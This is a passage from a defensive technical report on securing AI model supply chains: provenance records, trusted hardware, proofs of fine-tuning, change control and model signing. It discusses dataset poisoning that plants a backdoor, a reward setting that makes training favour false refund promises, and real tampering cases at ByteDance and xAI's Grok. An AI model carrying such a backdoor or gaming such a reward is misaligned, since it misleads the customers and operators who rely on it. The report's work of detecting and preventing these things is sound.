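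A pipeline can reach any level with weak dataset versioning, even though data shapes a model more than anything else on the list. Teams don't always assign a new version number when they clean, copy or extend a dataset. A training service could meet every level 3 requirement and still record a dataset's name without its hash. A company that relies on such records should therefore require dataset hashes in its own policy.

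### Repeating a training run

Two training runs with identical inputs can produce different weights because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds up to 1.01. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel calculations, and the order in which they finish can vary. Over many training steps, the small differences grow.

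In 2024 Chaudhuri and colleagues called reproducible results "much more difficult to achieve" for training than for ordinary software. Since then, the problem has become largely one of slower training. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training, which forces a fixed order of operations, as increasingly standard in industry. It reports that determinism can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, and offers a scheduling method that makes one of the slow steps up to 1.28 times as fast. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end.

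Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat, because the model generates its own training material during the run and a small numerical difference can change what it writes. Even so, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a project that made such training fully reproducible.

Determinism on one cluster does not guarantee that an outsider with different chips can reproduce the results. *OPEN-1B* (2026) addresses this with mathematical operations that give the same bits on CPUs and on GPUs from NVIDIA and Apple. The project published its full dataset, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat any step of the pretraining run on a home computer and compare the weights. The matrix multiplications ran several times slower than in standard software, which may be acceptable for a small open model but would be much harder to accept for a company whose training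 runs already take months.

### Three ways to capture the record

A provenance record needs a source of information about what a run read and wrote. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three such sources, which differ in how much they cover and how easily someone could bypass them.

| Method | Coverage | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in data and checkpoint libraries | Jobs that use those libraries | Open the file another way, or alter the library |
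| Mining infrastructure logs | All file access on the logged storage | Bring data in by a route that the storage does not log |
| Sandbox with declared inputs | Everything the job reads or writes | Escape from the sandbox, or train elsewhere |

Logs written by a data-loading library are the easiest to interpret, because the library can record exactly what it loads, such as version 2 of the support chats. But a researcher who opens the file with ordinary Python commands leaves no entry, even if she isn't trying to hide anything. Code inside the job can also change what the library records, a weakness this method shares with signing inside a build step.

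Infrastructure logs come from the storage system, which the training job does not control, so a job is unlikely to bypass them by accident. But they are hard to interpret. If a log shows that an account opened 40,000 files in one night, somebody has to work out which dataset the files belonged to and which of the account's runs used them. Reading a dataset to test a model also looks the same as reading it for training. A determined insider could avoid the logs by hiding examples in the training code or downloading them during the run.

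With a sandbox, each job declares its inputs and outputs in advance, and the platform blocks access to anything else. This gives the most reliable record, since undeclared data never reaches the job. It works only if the organization makes every team use it. Researchers who rarely know beforehand what data they will need may resent it.

Google was considering using infrastructure logs to fill gaps in the record instead of sandboxing training completely. That compromise seems sensible for most organizations. If a file appears in the storage logs but not in the job's own record, either the library failed to record it or someone is hiding it, and both are worth investigating. Chaudhuri and colleagues also warn that provenance is difficult to add to an existing training workflow. They advise starting with permanent identifiers for every version of every dataset and model, because none of the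 three methods is much use if a name in the record can later refer to something else.

### The SLSA for Models demonstration

An ordinary build service can train a model small enough not to need accelerators, so a suitable platform already exists for such models. *SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept in Sigstore's model-transparency project, does this on GitHub Actions and Google Cloud. Its example trains a model on CIFAR10, a standard dataset of small labelled images.

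Sigstore's *SLSA for Models in GitHub Actions* explains how to generate and check a model's provenance. The user copies the repository, starts a workflow and chooses one of six file formats for the model. The workflow trains the model and produces two archives, one with the model and one with its provenance, which comes from SLSA's level 3 generator for GitHub. The user then gives a verification program the model, the provenance and the address of the expected repository. In the published example, the program finds the signature in Sigstore's public log, reports the builder and the commit, and passes the model. A company could run the same check automatically before deploying a model.

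The example shows that existing SLSA tools can handle a training run without changes to the format. It covers data less well, because the verification result includes the code's commit but no dataset hash. If a training script downloads its images by name, the commit fixes the name, but whoever controls the download can still change the images.

The project left GPUs and runs of several hours to future work, so it did not face the obstacles that make level 3 hard for large models. It had trouble with models stored as a directory of files, because the provenance and signing tools computed different hashes for them.

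### Evidence from trusted hardware

An outsider who relies on any of these records has to trust the organization that ran the training. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends that producers publish attestations about their models, but a dishonest producer can sign a false one. Trusted hardware shifts part of this trust to the company that made the chip.

A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. When the program starts, the processor hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote user can then check which software is running before trusting its output.

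Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, use this feature to record the whole life of a model, from data preparation to deployment. They work at Intel, and their prototype uses an Intel technology called TDX. It operates as follows:

1. A program called the attestation client hashes each dataset, model and settings file that enters a pipeline, and asks a verification service to check it.
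2. The pipeline runs inside the trusted environment while the client records changes to the weights and settings.
3. At the end, the client signs a record of the run with a key generated inside the environment. The record includes the hash of the earlier record for each input.
4. A public log, based on Sigstore's Rekor, stores the record.

Atlas strengthens the link between runs by including the hash of each earlier record. The payment company's SLSA record identifies Harbor only by the hash of its weights, so a dishonest lab could later publish a different account of how it trained the same file. In Atlas, the new account would not match the hash in the company's record.

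A verifier first checks the signatures and file hashes, then the hardware's evidence about what ran, and finally the chain of earlier records, as far back as its policy requires. Spoczynski and colleagues tested the system on two projects, one fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and the other fine-tuning search-ranking models built on language models with about two billion weights. Training took less than 8% longer, mostly because the system had to generate records. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel reduced verification time by up to half.

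They describe these results as preliminary, and neither project resembles the training of a large model. The prototype's guarantees came from the main processor, while support for attesting GPUs was still immature. Coordinating trusted environments across many machines was left to future work.

Hardware makers have since closed much of the GPU gap. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between the processor and its GPUs and lets a verifier check evidence from both. In *EnclaveX* (2026), such a check took about 1.2 seconds, which is negligible for a run that lasts days. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted link slows an 8-billion-parameter model by under 7% when it answers requests, and that the slowdown is near zero for a 70-billion-parameter model. Training sends far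 more data between machines, so these figures may not apply to it.

Large training runs still don't fit on one trusted machine. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls training large models inside trusted hardware impractical and proposes checking samples of the training instead. Ordinary GPUs train the model and save hashes of the intermediate states. A trusted processor later repeats selected parts of the training and compares the results. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) takes a similar approach to training with privacy guarantees.

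The protection depends on how many parts an attacker has to alter. If the verifier repeats a random tenth of the run, it has about a 65% chance of catching someone who altered ten parts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but only a 10% chance of catching someone who altered one. The verifier must also choose the sample after the trainer has committed to the hashes, or the trainer could cheat only in the parts it doesn't expect to be checked.

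Trusted hardware has another weakness. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, manufacturers have kept overheads low partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. A developer who rents machines may accept that risk, since a cloud company has a reputation to lose. A regulator who wants evidence about a developer's training has more reason to worry if the developer owns the data centre and can open the machines.

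### Proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it, and it does not depend on trusted hardware. A developer could use one to prove that a model came from declared data and settings while keeping the data and weights secret.

Most work on large models has concentrated on fine-tuning, and in particular on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a large matrix of weights W, LoRA leaves it frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses

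W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many as W. Because fewer weights change, there is less to prove, although the proof must still cover the model's calculations with the frozen weights.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves that every part of a LoRA training step was computed correctly: the model's prediction, the calculation of how each trained weight should change, and the change itself. The trainer first commits to the numbers and cannot change them later. The system then expresses each matrix multiplication as an equation between polynomials and tests the equation at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a trainer with even one wrong number will almost certainly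 fail the test. For operations that do not reduce to addition and multiplication, the trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct answers.

They measured the cost of one training step on a single example, using one NVIDIA A100 GPU.

| | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | OPT, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Making the commitments | 156 seconds | 554 seconds |
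| Generating the proof | 122 seconds | 249 seconds |
| Verifying the proof | 1.9 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Size of the commitments | 136 MB | 233 MB |

Verification is fast, but these time and data requirements apply to every example. If they simply add up, one pass through 10,000 examples would take about 32 days for the smaller model and 93 days for the larger one. The verifier would receive more than a terabyte of commitments and spend at least five hours checking the results.

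*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reduces the verifier's work by merging the proofs of all the training steps into one. The paper reports that the final proof is about 4 MB and takes under 200 milliseconds to check. Generating the proof for each step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. At 16.8 seconds per step, generating proofs for 10,000 steps would take nearly two days without parallel machines.

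The system also ties the proof to the training data. Before training, the developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree in which each entry covers an example, its source and licence, and the code that prepared it. The developer then proves that every batch came from that tree and that the run stayed within stated limits, such as a cap on medical examples. When the researchers deliberately changed the learning rate partway through training, the proof failed.

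Their figures need some caution. They describe training for one pass over mixtures of at most 200,000 examples, plus some smaller sets, in batches of 64. That is fewer than 4,000 steps, yet they report results for passes of 10,000 steps. The proofs use simplified arithmetic, which raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. A proof doesn't cover a model trained in the normal way, so a developer who wants to use one has to release the slightly different model trained with the simplified arithmetic.

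Work published in 2026 has not yet extended proofs to large pretraining runs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers fourteen model configurations with up to 13 billion weights, but it estimates the times by adding up measurements of individual operations on artificial data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning of this kind the natural starting point and describes an alternative that takes less computation, in which the developer proves that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation doesn't grow with the length of the run because the proof covers only the result, not how the developer reached it. For the same reason, the proof could not replace the records that the lab and the payment company used to trace the poisoned posts.

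### An accurate record of an unsafe model

If the lab had trained Harbor entirely inside trusted hardware and published a proof of every step, the evidence would confirm that Harbor had learned from forum-posts-v4 as declared, including the malicious posts. The attacker planted those posts before the lab computed the dataset's hash, so the hash matches and every later check passes.

Recording more about the data helps only if the descriptions are accurate. For example, a proof that medical examples stayed below a cap depends on those examples being labelled as medical. An attacker who can add examples to a dataset can often choose their labels too. If the attacker labels medical examples as something else, the proof can still be valid even though the run exceeded the cap.

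Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor in a model's behavior. They suggest that a company quarantine a model when it has too little evidence about it, but a poisoned model may come with complete and genuine evidence. As Koch notes, signed provenance is not automatically proof of safety, so developers still have to inspect the data and test the model. A model can fail those tests even when nobody has tampered with it. For example, Harbor might learn to give confident but false advice about refunds from thousands of sincere posts by people who misunderstood the rules.

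## Controlling changes to data, training settings, weights and prompts

A provenance record can show that Harbor was trained on forum-posts-v4 without showing who approved the dataset. Source code review doesn't fill this gap, because the lab could run the same reviewed training script on two datasets and get two models that behave quite differently. The payment company could then change how its model answers customers by editing a paragraph of instructions. An attacker who can't get past code review can look for a dataset, prompt or other input that nobody reviews as code.

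| What changes | What a reviewer can read | What needs a machine or a sample | Where to enforce approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The code and rules that select the data | The examples themselves | When a training job requests the dataset |
| Reward and training settings | All of them, if they are in a file | Their effect on the model | When a job starts or resumes |
| Checkpoint | Nothing useful | Its hash, its origin and its test results | When a server or another job loads it |
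| System prompt and serving settings | All of them | Their effect on the answers | When the server loads them |

### Why nobody can read a whole dataset

A reviewer who spends a minute on each example and works eight hours a day without a break can check 480 examples a day. At that rate, she would need 417 working days to review a fine-tuning set of 200,000 examples, which is small. Reviewing large datasets this way is impractical. Zhidongxi's *前字节实习生创办世界模型公司，估值已达2亿美元* (2026) reports that one start-up plans to train a model on 100 million hours of video. One person watching at normal speed for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 50,000 years to finish. Datasets may also change frequently, and Chaudhuri and colleagues doubt that people could review them with much confidence after every transformation.

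Reading a random sample takes far less time but easily misses a rare problem. If a share r of the examples is malicious, a sample of n examples includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose forum-posts-v4 has 10 million posts and an attacker planted 300 of them. A full day's sample of 480 posts has about a 1.4% chance of including one. For a 95% chance of including one, the lab would have to read about 100,000 posts, which is more than 200 days' work. The reader would still have to recognize the post as malicious. Sampling is much better at finding common faults. If a cleaning script mislabels 5% of posts, a sample of about 60 has a 95% chance of including a mislabeled one.

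The lab can do better by sampling only what changed. If version 4 added 20,000 posts to a version the lab already trusted, a program can find the new posts by comparing hashes of individual posts. The 300 malicious posts now make up 1.5% of the material, so a random sample of 200 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and one person can read that many in an afternoon. This method doesn't work for a dataset's first version or for a dataset that the lab collects afresh each time, because neither builds on an earlier version.

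### Reviewing the rules that select the data

The code that collects, filters and labels the data is usually short enough to read. If an engineer adds a forum to the list of permitted sources, a colleague can ask why. But a small change to a filter can let in a surprising amount of material, so the proposal should include the number of posts the new rule adds and removes, and a random sample of each.

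Reviewing the data-cleaning code doesn't stop someone from editing its output. A second machine can check for this by running the approved code on a frozen copy of the input and comparing the hashes of the two outputs. If an engineer inserted posts by hand after the filter ran, the hashes won't match. This should be easier than repeating a training run, since most cleaning runs on ordinary processors. The check doesn't work for labels that people assigned, so the lab would have to ask someone else to relabel a random sample of those.

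The lab also needs a way to enforce approval. It could keep a list of approved datasets and their hashes in a text file on a protected branch, and have its training service refuse any dataset not on the list. Moving from version 4 to version 5 would then be a one-line change that a second person approves after reading the report and the samples. The service must apply the same check to data that someone adds to a running job, or people could easily bypass approval that way.

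Recording a dataset's hash reveals changes but doesn't undo them. ITHome's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes a Beijing company that moved one department's data to a new cluster and told staff to stop using the old one. They all acknowledged the message, but at least one old login still worked. In September 2024 an engineer used it to run a command that deleted another department's folder of models and their training data. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced and stopped it, and it affected about 89 terabytes. The engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison. Closing the account would have enforced the company's rule, and a copy that ordinary accounts could not alter would have limited the loss.

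### Reward and training settings

Training settings fit in a short file, so a reviewer can read every change, but predicting what a change will do is harder. Suppose the payment company improves its refund model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score, called the reward. Here the reward is the customer's satisfaction, minus a penalty if the model promises a refund that the rules forbid.

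| Answer | Satisfaction | Score with a penalty of 1.0 | Score with a penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promise of a refund | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Honest refusal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With a penalty of 1.0, training favors the honest refusal. If an engineer lowers the penalty to 0.1, the false promise scores twice as well as the refusal, even though the data and code haven't changed. A reviewer would see one changed number in a file where people often adjust numbers.

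The training service can automatically reject values outside an agreed range, or run a short trial with the old and new settings and compare the results on a fixed set of questions. Those questions need the same protection as the settings, because anyone who can edit them can hide the effects of a harmful change. When the reward comes from another model, that model's weights contain most of the reward rule, so the company has to control those weights as it would any other checkpoint.

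The training service should read its settings only from an approved revision. Researchers can still try unapproved settings, as they can with exploratory code, if the company refuses to release any model trained with those settings.

### The ByteDance intern

Approved settings do little good if someone can alter the software on the training machines. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August. In a statement quoted by Futurism, it said he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, but that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. According to Wang and Jin of the news site Shine, the company said in an internal memo in November that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources.

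ByteDance sued Tian Keyu, an intern it had fired, for 8 million yuan. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the court rejected that claim but awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, and that ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) sets out two conflicting accounts of how much the former intern did. He says he used a program to stall or stop another intern's jobs about five times over ten days because that intern was taking colleagues' computing resources. He admits breaking the rules but denies touching anyone else's experiments and rejects the word "poisoning".

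Five of his former colleagues, who gave their names, have made unproven allegations about a campaign that began in March. They say he added noise to the weights of a text encoder, a component that turns text into numbers for the model being trained. They also say he altered the optimizer, the code that adjusts a model's weights, so that training increased the model's errors, and doubled the size of its steps while the logs showed normal values. Another alleged edit shuffled the data according to the clock, so nobody could replay a fault to find its cause.

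The colleagues say they found the tampering by chance. On 30 July, someone investigating a faulty job noticed altered data-loading code in one machine's copy of PyTorch. Login records showed that only the intern and the machine's owner had used it. By then the team had spent months debugging, because faults on a few machines among many can just as easily be a sign of bad hardware.

In both accounts, one user could interfere with another's training job, so the missing control was isolation between users. No Source level would have covered the edits to an installed library that the colleagues describe, because such edits never pass through the repository. Build level 3 would have covered them if the team had run its training as isolated builds, each in a fresh environment made from approved software. SLSA does not aim to prevent one user from stopping another's job, since this does not tamper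 with the model, but the same isolation would probably have prevented it.

Even without full isolation, a training service could hash the installed libraries and any pretrained weights before each job and compare the hashes with those of the approved versions. This would miss edits made while the job was running. If training is deterministic, the team can catch some of those edits by repeating a few hundred steps on a clean machine and comparing the resulting weights.

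### Checkpoints

A change to a checkpoint's weights is easy to hide because nobody can tell what the weights do by reading them. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that an insider could overwrite a few chosen weights to cause unexpected behavior. They cite a demonstration in which someone edited a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. An edit aimed at one subject could leave the model's scores on general tests almost unchanged.

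A reviewer needs to know where a weights file came from. If only the training service's account can write to the storage that holds release candidates, nobody can edit a file there by hand. Google planned to tie each model to the account that trained it, so that it would notice if an insider later replaced the weights. When write access is restricted this way, averaging, quantization and other conversions must also run as recorded jobs, because an exception for conversions would let someone upload any weights they liked.

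Two people can then approve a particular hash for release after checking its training record and comparing its test results with the previous model's. Rules requiring two people for access to the weights support this if they cover writing as well as reading.

### System prompts and serving settings

A system prompt is text that the operator gives a deployed model before each user's message, such as "Check the order before you promise a refund." Other serving settings determine which checkpoint the server loads, which tools the model may use and which filters check its answers. Changes to any of these can take effect within seconds, without training.

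Two-person review suits prompts. A reviewer can read the whole text in a few minutes, and a program can run the same few hundred test questions under the old and new prompts and show her the answers that differ. Serving settings also need a reliable record of what ran. The intern's former colleagues further allege that, for an internal trial, he served a freely available image model in place of the team's own and had the system silently add the word "City" to every request so that comparisons wouldn't expose the swap. He had not responded to iFeng when it published the allegation. A log of the checkpoint's hash and the exact text sent to the model would settle such a dispute.

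xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had trouble with prompt changes twice in 2025. On 14 May its chatbot Grok began telling users of X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It added: "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

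xAI did not disclose how the person got around the review, and the answer determines which SLSA level would have helped:

- If someone pushed the change to an unprotected branch, or an administrator switched the rule off, Source level 3 would have covered it as long as xAI's own rules required review. Level 4 would have required a second person in any case.
- If someone edited the prompt on the live service, no Source level would have covered it. The server itself would have had to refuse any prompt without evidence of approval, much as Google's Borg refuses unapproved programs.
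- If a colleague approved the change without reading it, the process would have met level 4 and still failed.

xAI promised further measures so that employees could no longer change the prompt without review, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. This suggests that until then the review was something employees were supposed to do and the system did not enforce. xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone can comment on changes. That should discourage quiet edits, but readers have no way to confirm that the servers load the published text.

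### Emergency changes and rollbacks

A company that strictly enforces approval of changes needs a plan for emergencies, such as a model insulting customers at night when only one engineer is available. Otherwise, somebody will keep an administrator's password for emergencies, and an attacker can use it too.

Few of these changes are ever urgent. A new dataset affects customers only after training, which takes long enough for a second person to wake up. Prompts and serving settings are different, because a bad one does harm until someone replaces it. Training runs are in between. If Harbor's run fails at midnight and its 512 GPUs cost $2 an hour each, waiting eight hours for an approval wastes about $8,200. A policy for the lab and the payment company might look like this, with invented limits:

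| Emergency change | Who may act alone | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a recently approved prompt or checkpoint | Any engineer on call | None |
| Switch off a tool or feature | Any engineer on call | 24 hours |
| Resume training with a setting inside an agreed range | The training engineer on call | 12 hours |
| Write new prompt text | Nobody; a second engineer on call must approve | Not applicable |
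| Add a dataset or replace weights by hand | Nobody | Not applicable |

Under this policy, one person can restore an approved state or turn something off in an emergency, but can't introduce anything new. If a model starts insulting users, an engineer can immediately restore yesterday's prompt. But nobody could use the emergency route at three in the morning to write an instruction for a chatbot to promote a political claim.

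An attacker may try to roll back to an old version with a known flaw, so the company should remove a version from the list of permitted rollbacks when it finds a serious problem in it. The company also has to keep prompts and checkpoints together, since an old checkpoint may behave badly with a prompt written for its successor.

Temporary changes should have time limits because people forget about them. When a limit expires, the system should automatically restore the last approved settings unless a second person has approved the change through the normal process. For a training run, that would mean pausing the job and keeping its latest checkpoint out of any release until someone has reviewed the change. A later review alone is a weaker control because the change stays in place if nobody does the review.

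The override record should include who made the change, when, why and exactly what changed, and the person using the override must not be able to edit the record. An immediate alert, like the one Google's override for Borg sends, is particularly useful against a stolen account, because the real owner may see an alert about an emergency she knows nothing about. Someone other than the engineer should review each use on the next working day and also check the total number of uses. If a team uses the override every week, its normal approval process is probably too slow, and people there will soon start ignoring the alerts.

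Where possible, teams should make an emergency change through a temporary server setting, without changing the protected branch. This avoids a gap in the branch's approval record like the one the payment team's overnight fix left.

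## Signing models and checking them before deployment

Two people at the payment company can approve a checkpoint by its hash, but their approval protects customers only if the server loads the same file. A model may pass through a public hub, a storage bucket and several disks before it reaches the server. Model signing lets the server compare the files it is about to load with a list the producer signed.

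### From a model directory to a signed manifest

A model is usually a directory of files. Besides the weights, it may contain settings, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads) and a chat template, which arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into a single text. If the producer signed each file separately, users would have many signatures to check and no proof that the files belonged together. The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing format, OMS, puts one signature on the whole directory. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, describes how it works:

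1. The signing program hashes every file. It can hash many files in parallel, and it can split a very large file into portions and hash each one.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, in a standard order and layout. It can also compute a single root hash for the whole model.
3. It signs the manifest, either with a short-lived key through Sigstore or with a traditional key and certificate. The signature goes into a separate file, so the same method works for any model format.
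4. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature and the signer, hashes the files on disk again, and compares each result with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

A simplified manifest for Harbor, the lab's language model, might look like this:

```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "harbor-7b",
      "digest": { "sha256": "c4e1...90ab" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "model-signature-v1",
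  "predicate": {
    "resources": [
      { "name": "chat_template.jinja", "digest": "8a77...12fe" },
      { "name": "config.json", "digest": "3d02...7f18" },
      { "name": "harbor-7b.safetensors", "digest": "51be...08d2" },
      { "name": "tokenizer.json", "digest": "e690...b54c" }
    ]
  }
}
```

If someone changes one character of the chat template, the check fails even though the weights are intact. The manifest is an in-toto statement, like build provenance. The root hash is a single value that a provenance record can use to identify a model made of many files.

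Listing the files separately also lets users check only the ones they need, for example when a hub offers the same weights in both SafeTensors and pickle format. But an attacker might add a file instead of changing one, so the program should refuse to load any file the manifest doesn't list. CoSAI suggests that hubs also reject added files.

A valid signature gives little assurance unless the user checks who signed the model, because anyone can sign a tampered model with their own account. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes as input the identity the user expects and the service that confirms it. For Harbor, the payment company would enter the identity of the lab's training workflow.

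CoSAI advises producers to sign models as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. When version 1.0 of the signing library came out in April 2025, Google recommended checking the signature when someone uploads the model to a hub, chooses it for an application, or trains it further. Google's guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, since an intruder who controls the training job can get malicious weights signed.

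Signing does not completely eliminate the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, although CoSAI claims it does. A hub can still remove the signature, and users who don't insist on one may accept the altered model. It can also serve an old version that the producer signed but later replaced because of a flaw.

### The cost of hashing a large model

Hashing a model requires reading every byte of it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) timed hashing on GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion weights that took up 8.6 GB in the tests. Hashing it on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm, compared with 34 seconds to save it to disk. A check at every load would therefore add a noticeable delay.

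Their system, Sentry, hashes the model on the GPU instead. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once, and combines the results in a Merkle tree. The largest speedup was 269-fold, but that was for SHA3, an algorithm that CPUs run slowly. For SHA-256, which many CPUs accelerate with special instructions, the speedup was at most 30-fold on the same workstation GPU and 52-fold on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The fastest version needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL, whereas a simpler version needed room for a second copy of the model.

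A Merkle root differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so a user can't compare Sentry's result with an ordinary manifest. The producer therefore has to sign the tree's root as well.

The published figures for larger models are rougher. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) say that a CPU can need several minutes to hash a 100 GB model. They also estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. Both figures are estimates, and they don't quite agree.

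Their other reason for using the GPU is security. If a CPU checks the weights and then sends them to a GPU, an attacker with access to the memory or the connection can change them after the check. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Hashing the weights on the GPU leaves less opportunity for it. The full design also relies on an Intel feature, not yet available when they wrote, that extends a trusted execution environment to the GPU.

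A more efficient approach is to hash the model while it downloads. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) compares this with hashing it afterwards.

| | 14 GB model | 140 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 seconds | 2,220 seconds |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 seconds | 2,220 seconds |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 seconds | 3,407 seconds |

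Hashing during the download added less than 0.1%, because one processor core can hash data faster than it arrives. Hashing the larger model afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. Reading from the disk probably took most of that time, so a faster disk would reduce it. The test machine had too little memory to hold 140 GB and had to read the whole file again, which would have taken about 18 minutes at the disk's rated speed.

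A check during download cannot catch later changes to the file on disk, so CoSAI recommends a second check immediately before the model is loaded into memory. The server has to read the file then anyway, so it can hash the data as it loads, on the CPU or the GPU, without reading the file twice.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a publisher that routinely signs its models. According to CoSAI, every NVIDIA model published in NGC, the company's catalogue, has carried an OMS signature since March 2025. This does not include models that other companies publish there.

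The April 2025 announcements include plans for Kaggle and Hugging Face but no adoption figures. Sigstore named both as hubs that could integrate the signing library, and Google said it planned to add the library to hubs' upload process. Sigstore also suggested that hubs could sign unsigned models when they are uploaded. Such a signature would show that a file had not changed since its upload, but not who made it or whether someone had tampered with it earlier.

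Checking has lagged behind signing. Kliukovkin, a software engineer who contributes to the open-source model-serving platform KServe, wrote in July 2026 that checking signatures when a server downloads a model was still manual. KServe runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Kubernetes can call an admission controller, a program that accepts or refuses each request to start software. This works well for ordinary software because it comes in a container image (a package with everything the program needs), which the request can identify by its hash.

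A helper program called the storage initializer usually downloads the model from a bucket or hub after Kubernetes has admitted the request, so admission checks cannot inspect the model's contents. An admission controller could check the download address, but the contents at that address may change before the download starts. Kliukovkin sorts the ways of delivering a model to KServe by whether an admission check can cover them.

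| How the model arrives | What fetches it | Can a check at admission cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| As a container image that runs beside the server | The container software | Yes, if the request gives a hash |
| As a container image attached like a read-only disk | The container software | Yes, if the request gives a hash |
| As a container image that KServe unpacks itself | The storage initializer | No |
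| As ordinary files from a bucket or hub | The storage initializer | No |

Even for a model attached like a disk, current admission tools need special configuration to find the image's hash in the request.

Moving models into container images can also make servers start faster, because machines keep copies of the images. Starting another server for the 140 GB model took 11.7 seconds on a machine that already had the image, compared with 40.7 minutes when KServe downloaded the files again. The first start took about twice as long as a plain download, so the benefit comes only when a machine serves the same model more than once.

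For models that remain ordinary files, Kliukovkin proposes putting the check in the storage initializer. An operator could specify the model's exact hash, an accepted signer, or both. The server would not start if the check failed for any reason, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking program. This strictness is necessary because an attacker who controls the storage can easily delete a signature. It also lets that attacker stop new servers from starting, a drawback Kliukovkin accepts. A milder mode would only issue warnings, and he says operators should not count it as protection.

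Checking only the signer is not enough. If the lab signs all its models with one identity, an attacker can replace Harbor with last year's version, or with a different model from the same lab, and the signature will still be valid. The proposal therefore also checks the model's name and, where available, its version. It is still an open question how to ensure that a version is recent enough.

The check happens once, before the server starts. Another program running alongside the server could alter the files afterwards, and if only the server restarts, it reuses the files without a new check. Red Hat ships a tool that also checks OMS signatures on Kubernetes, but it works on files already in place and has no information about how KServe fetched them.

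Kliukovkin wrote the proposal and the code for two of the delivery routes. KServe had accepted one of these, the route for images attached like a disk, but the signature check was still under review. The timings above cover hashing but not the signature check, which takes no longer for larger models.

### A gate that also checks training claims

A valid signature shows who released a model, but not whether the model meets the company's rules about training data or file formats. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that also checks those rules, somewhat as Google's Borg refuses programs that break a service's policy. A model would have to pass the gate before anyone could deploy it or train it further.

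The model arrives with two sets of signed claims. Training claims cover the data, code and settings used to train it. Release claims cover the file format, any code packaged with the weights, the results of security scans and tests, and the permissions the model needs, such as network access. Each claim identifies the model by its hash.

The gate checks the format and the signatures, scans the files for dangerous code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. It records the reasons in a form that other programs can read. For the payment company, the rules might be:

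| What the gate finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| All hashes match, the expected workflow signed the manifest, and the training record is complete | Allow |
| There is no signature | Quarantine |
| The training record names a dataset but gives no hash | Quarantine |
| An unknown account signed the manifest | Block |
| A file's hash differs from the manifest | Block |
| The training record includes forum-posts-v4, the poisoned dataset | Block |

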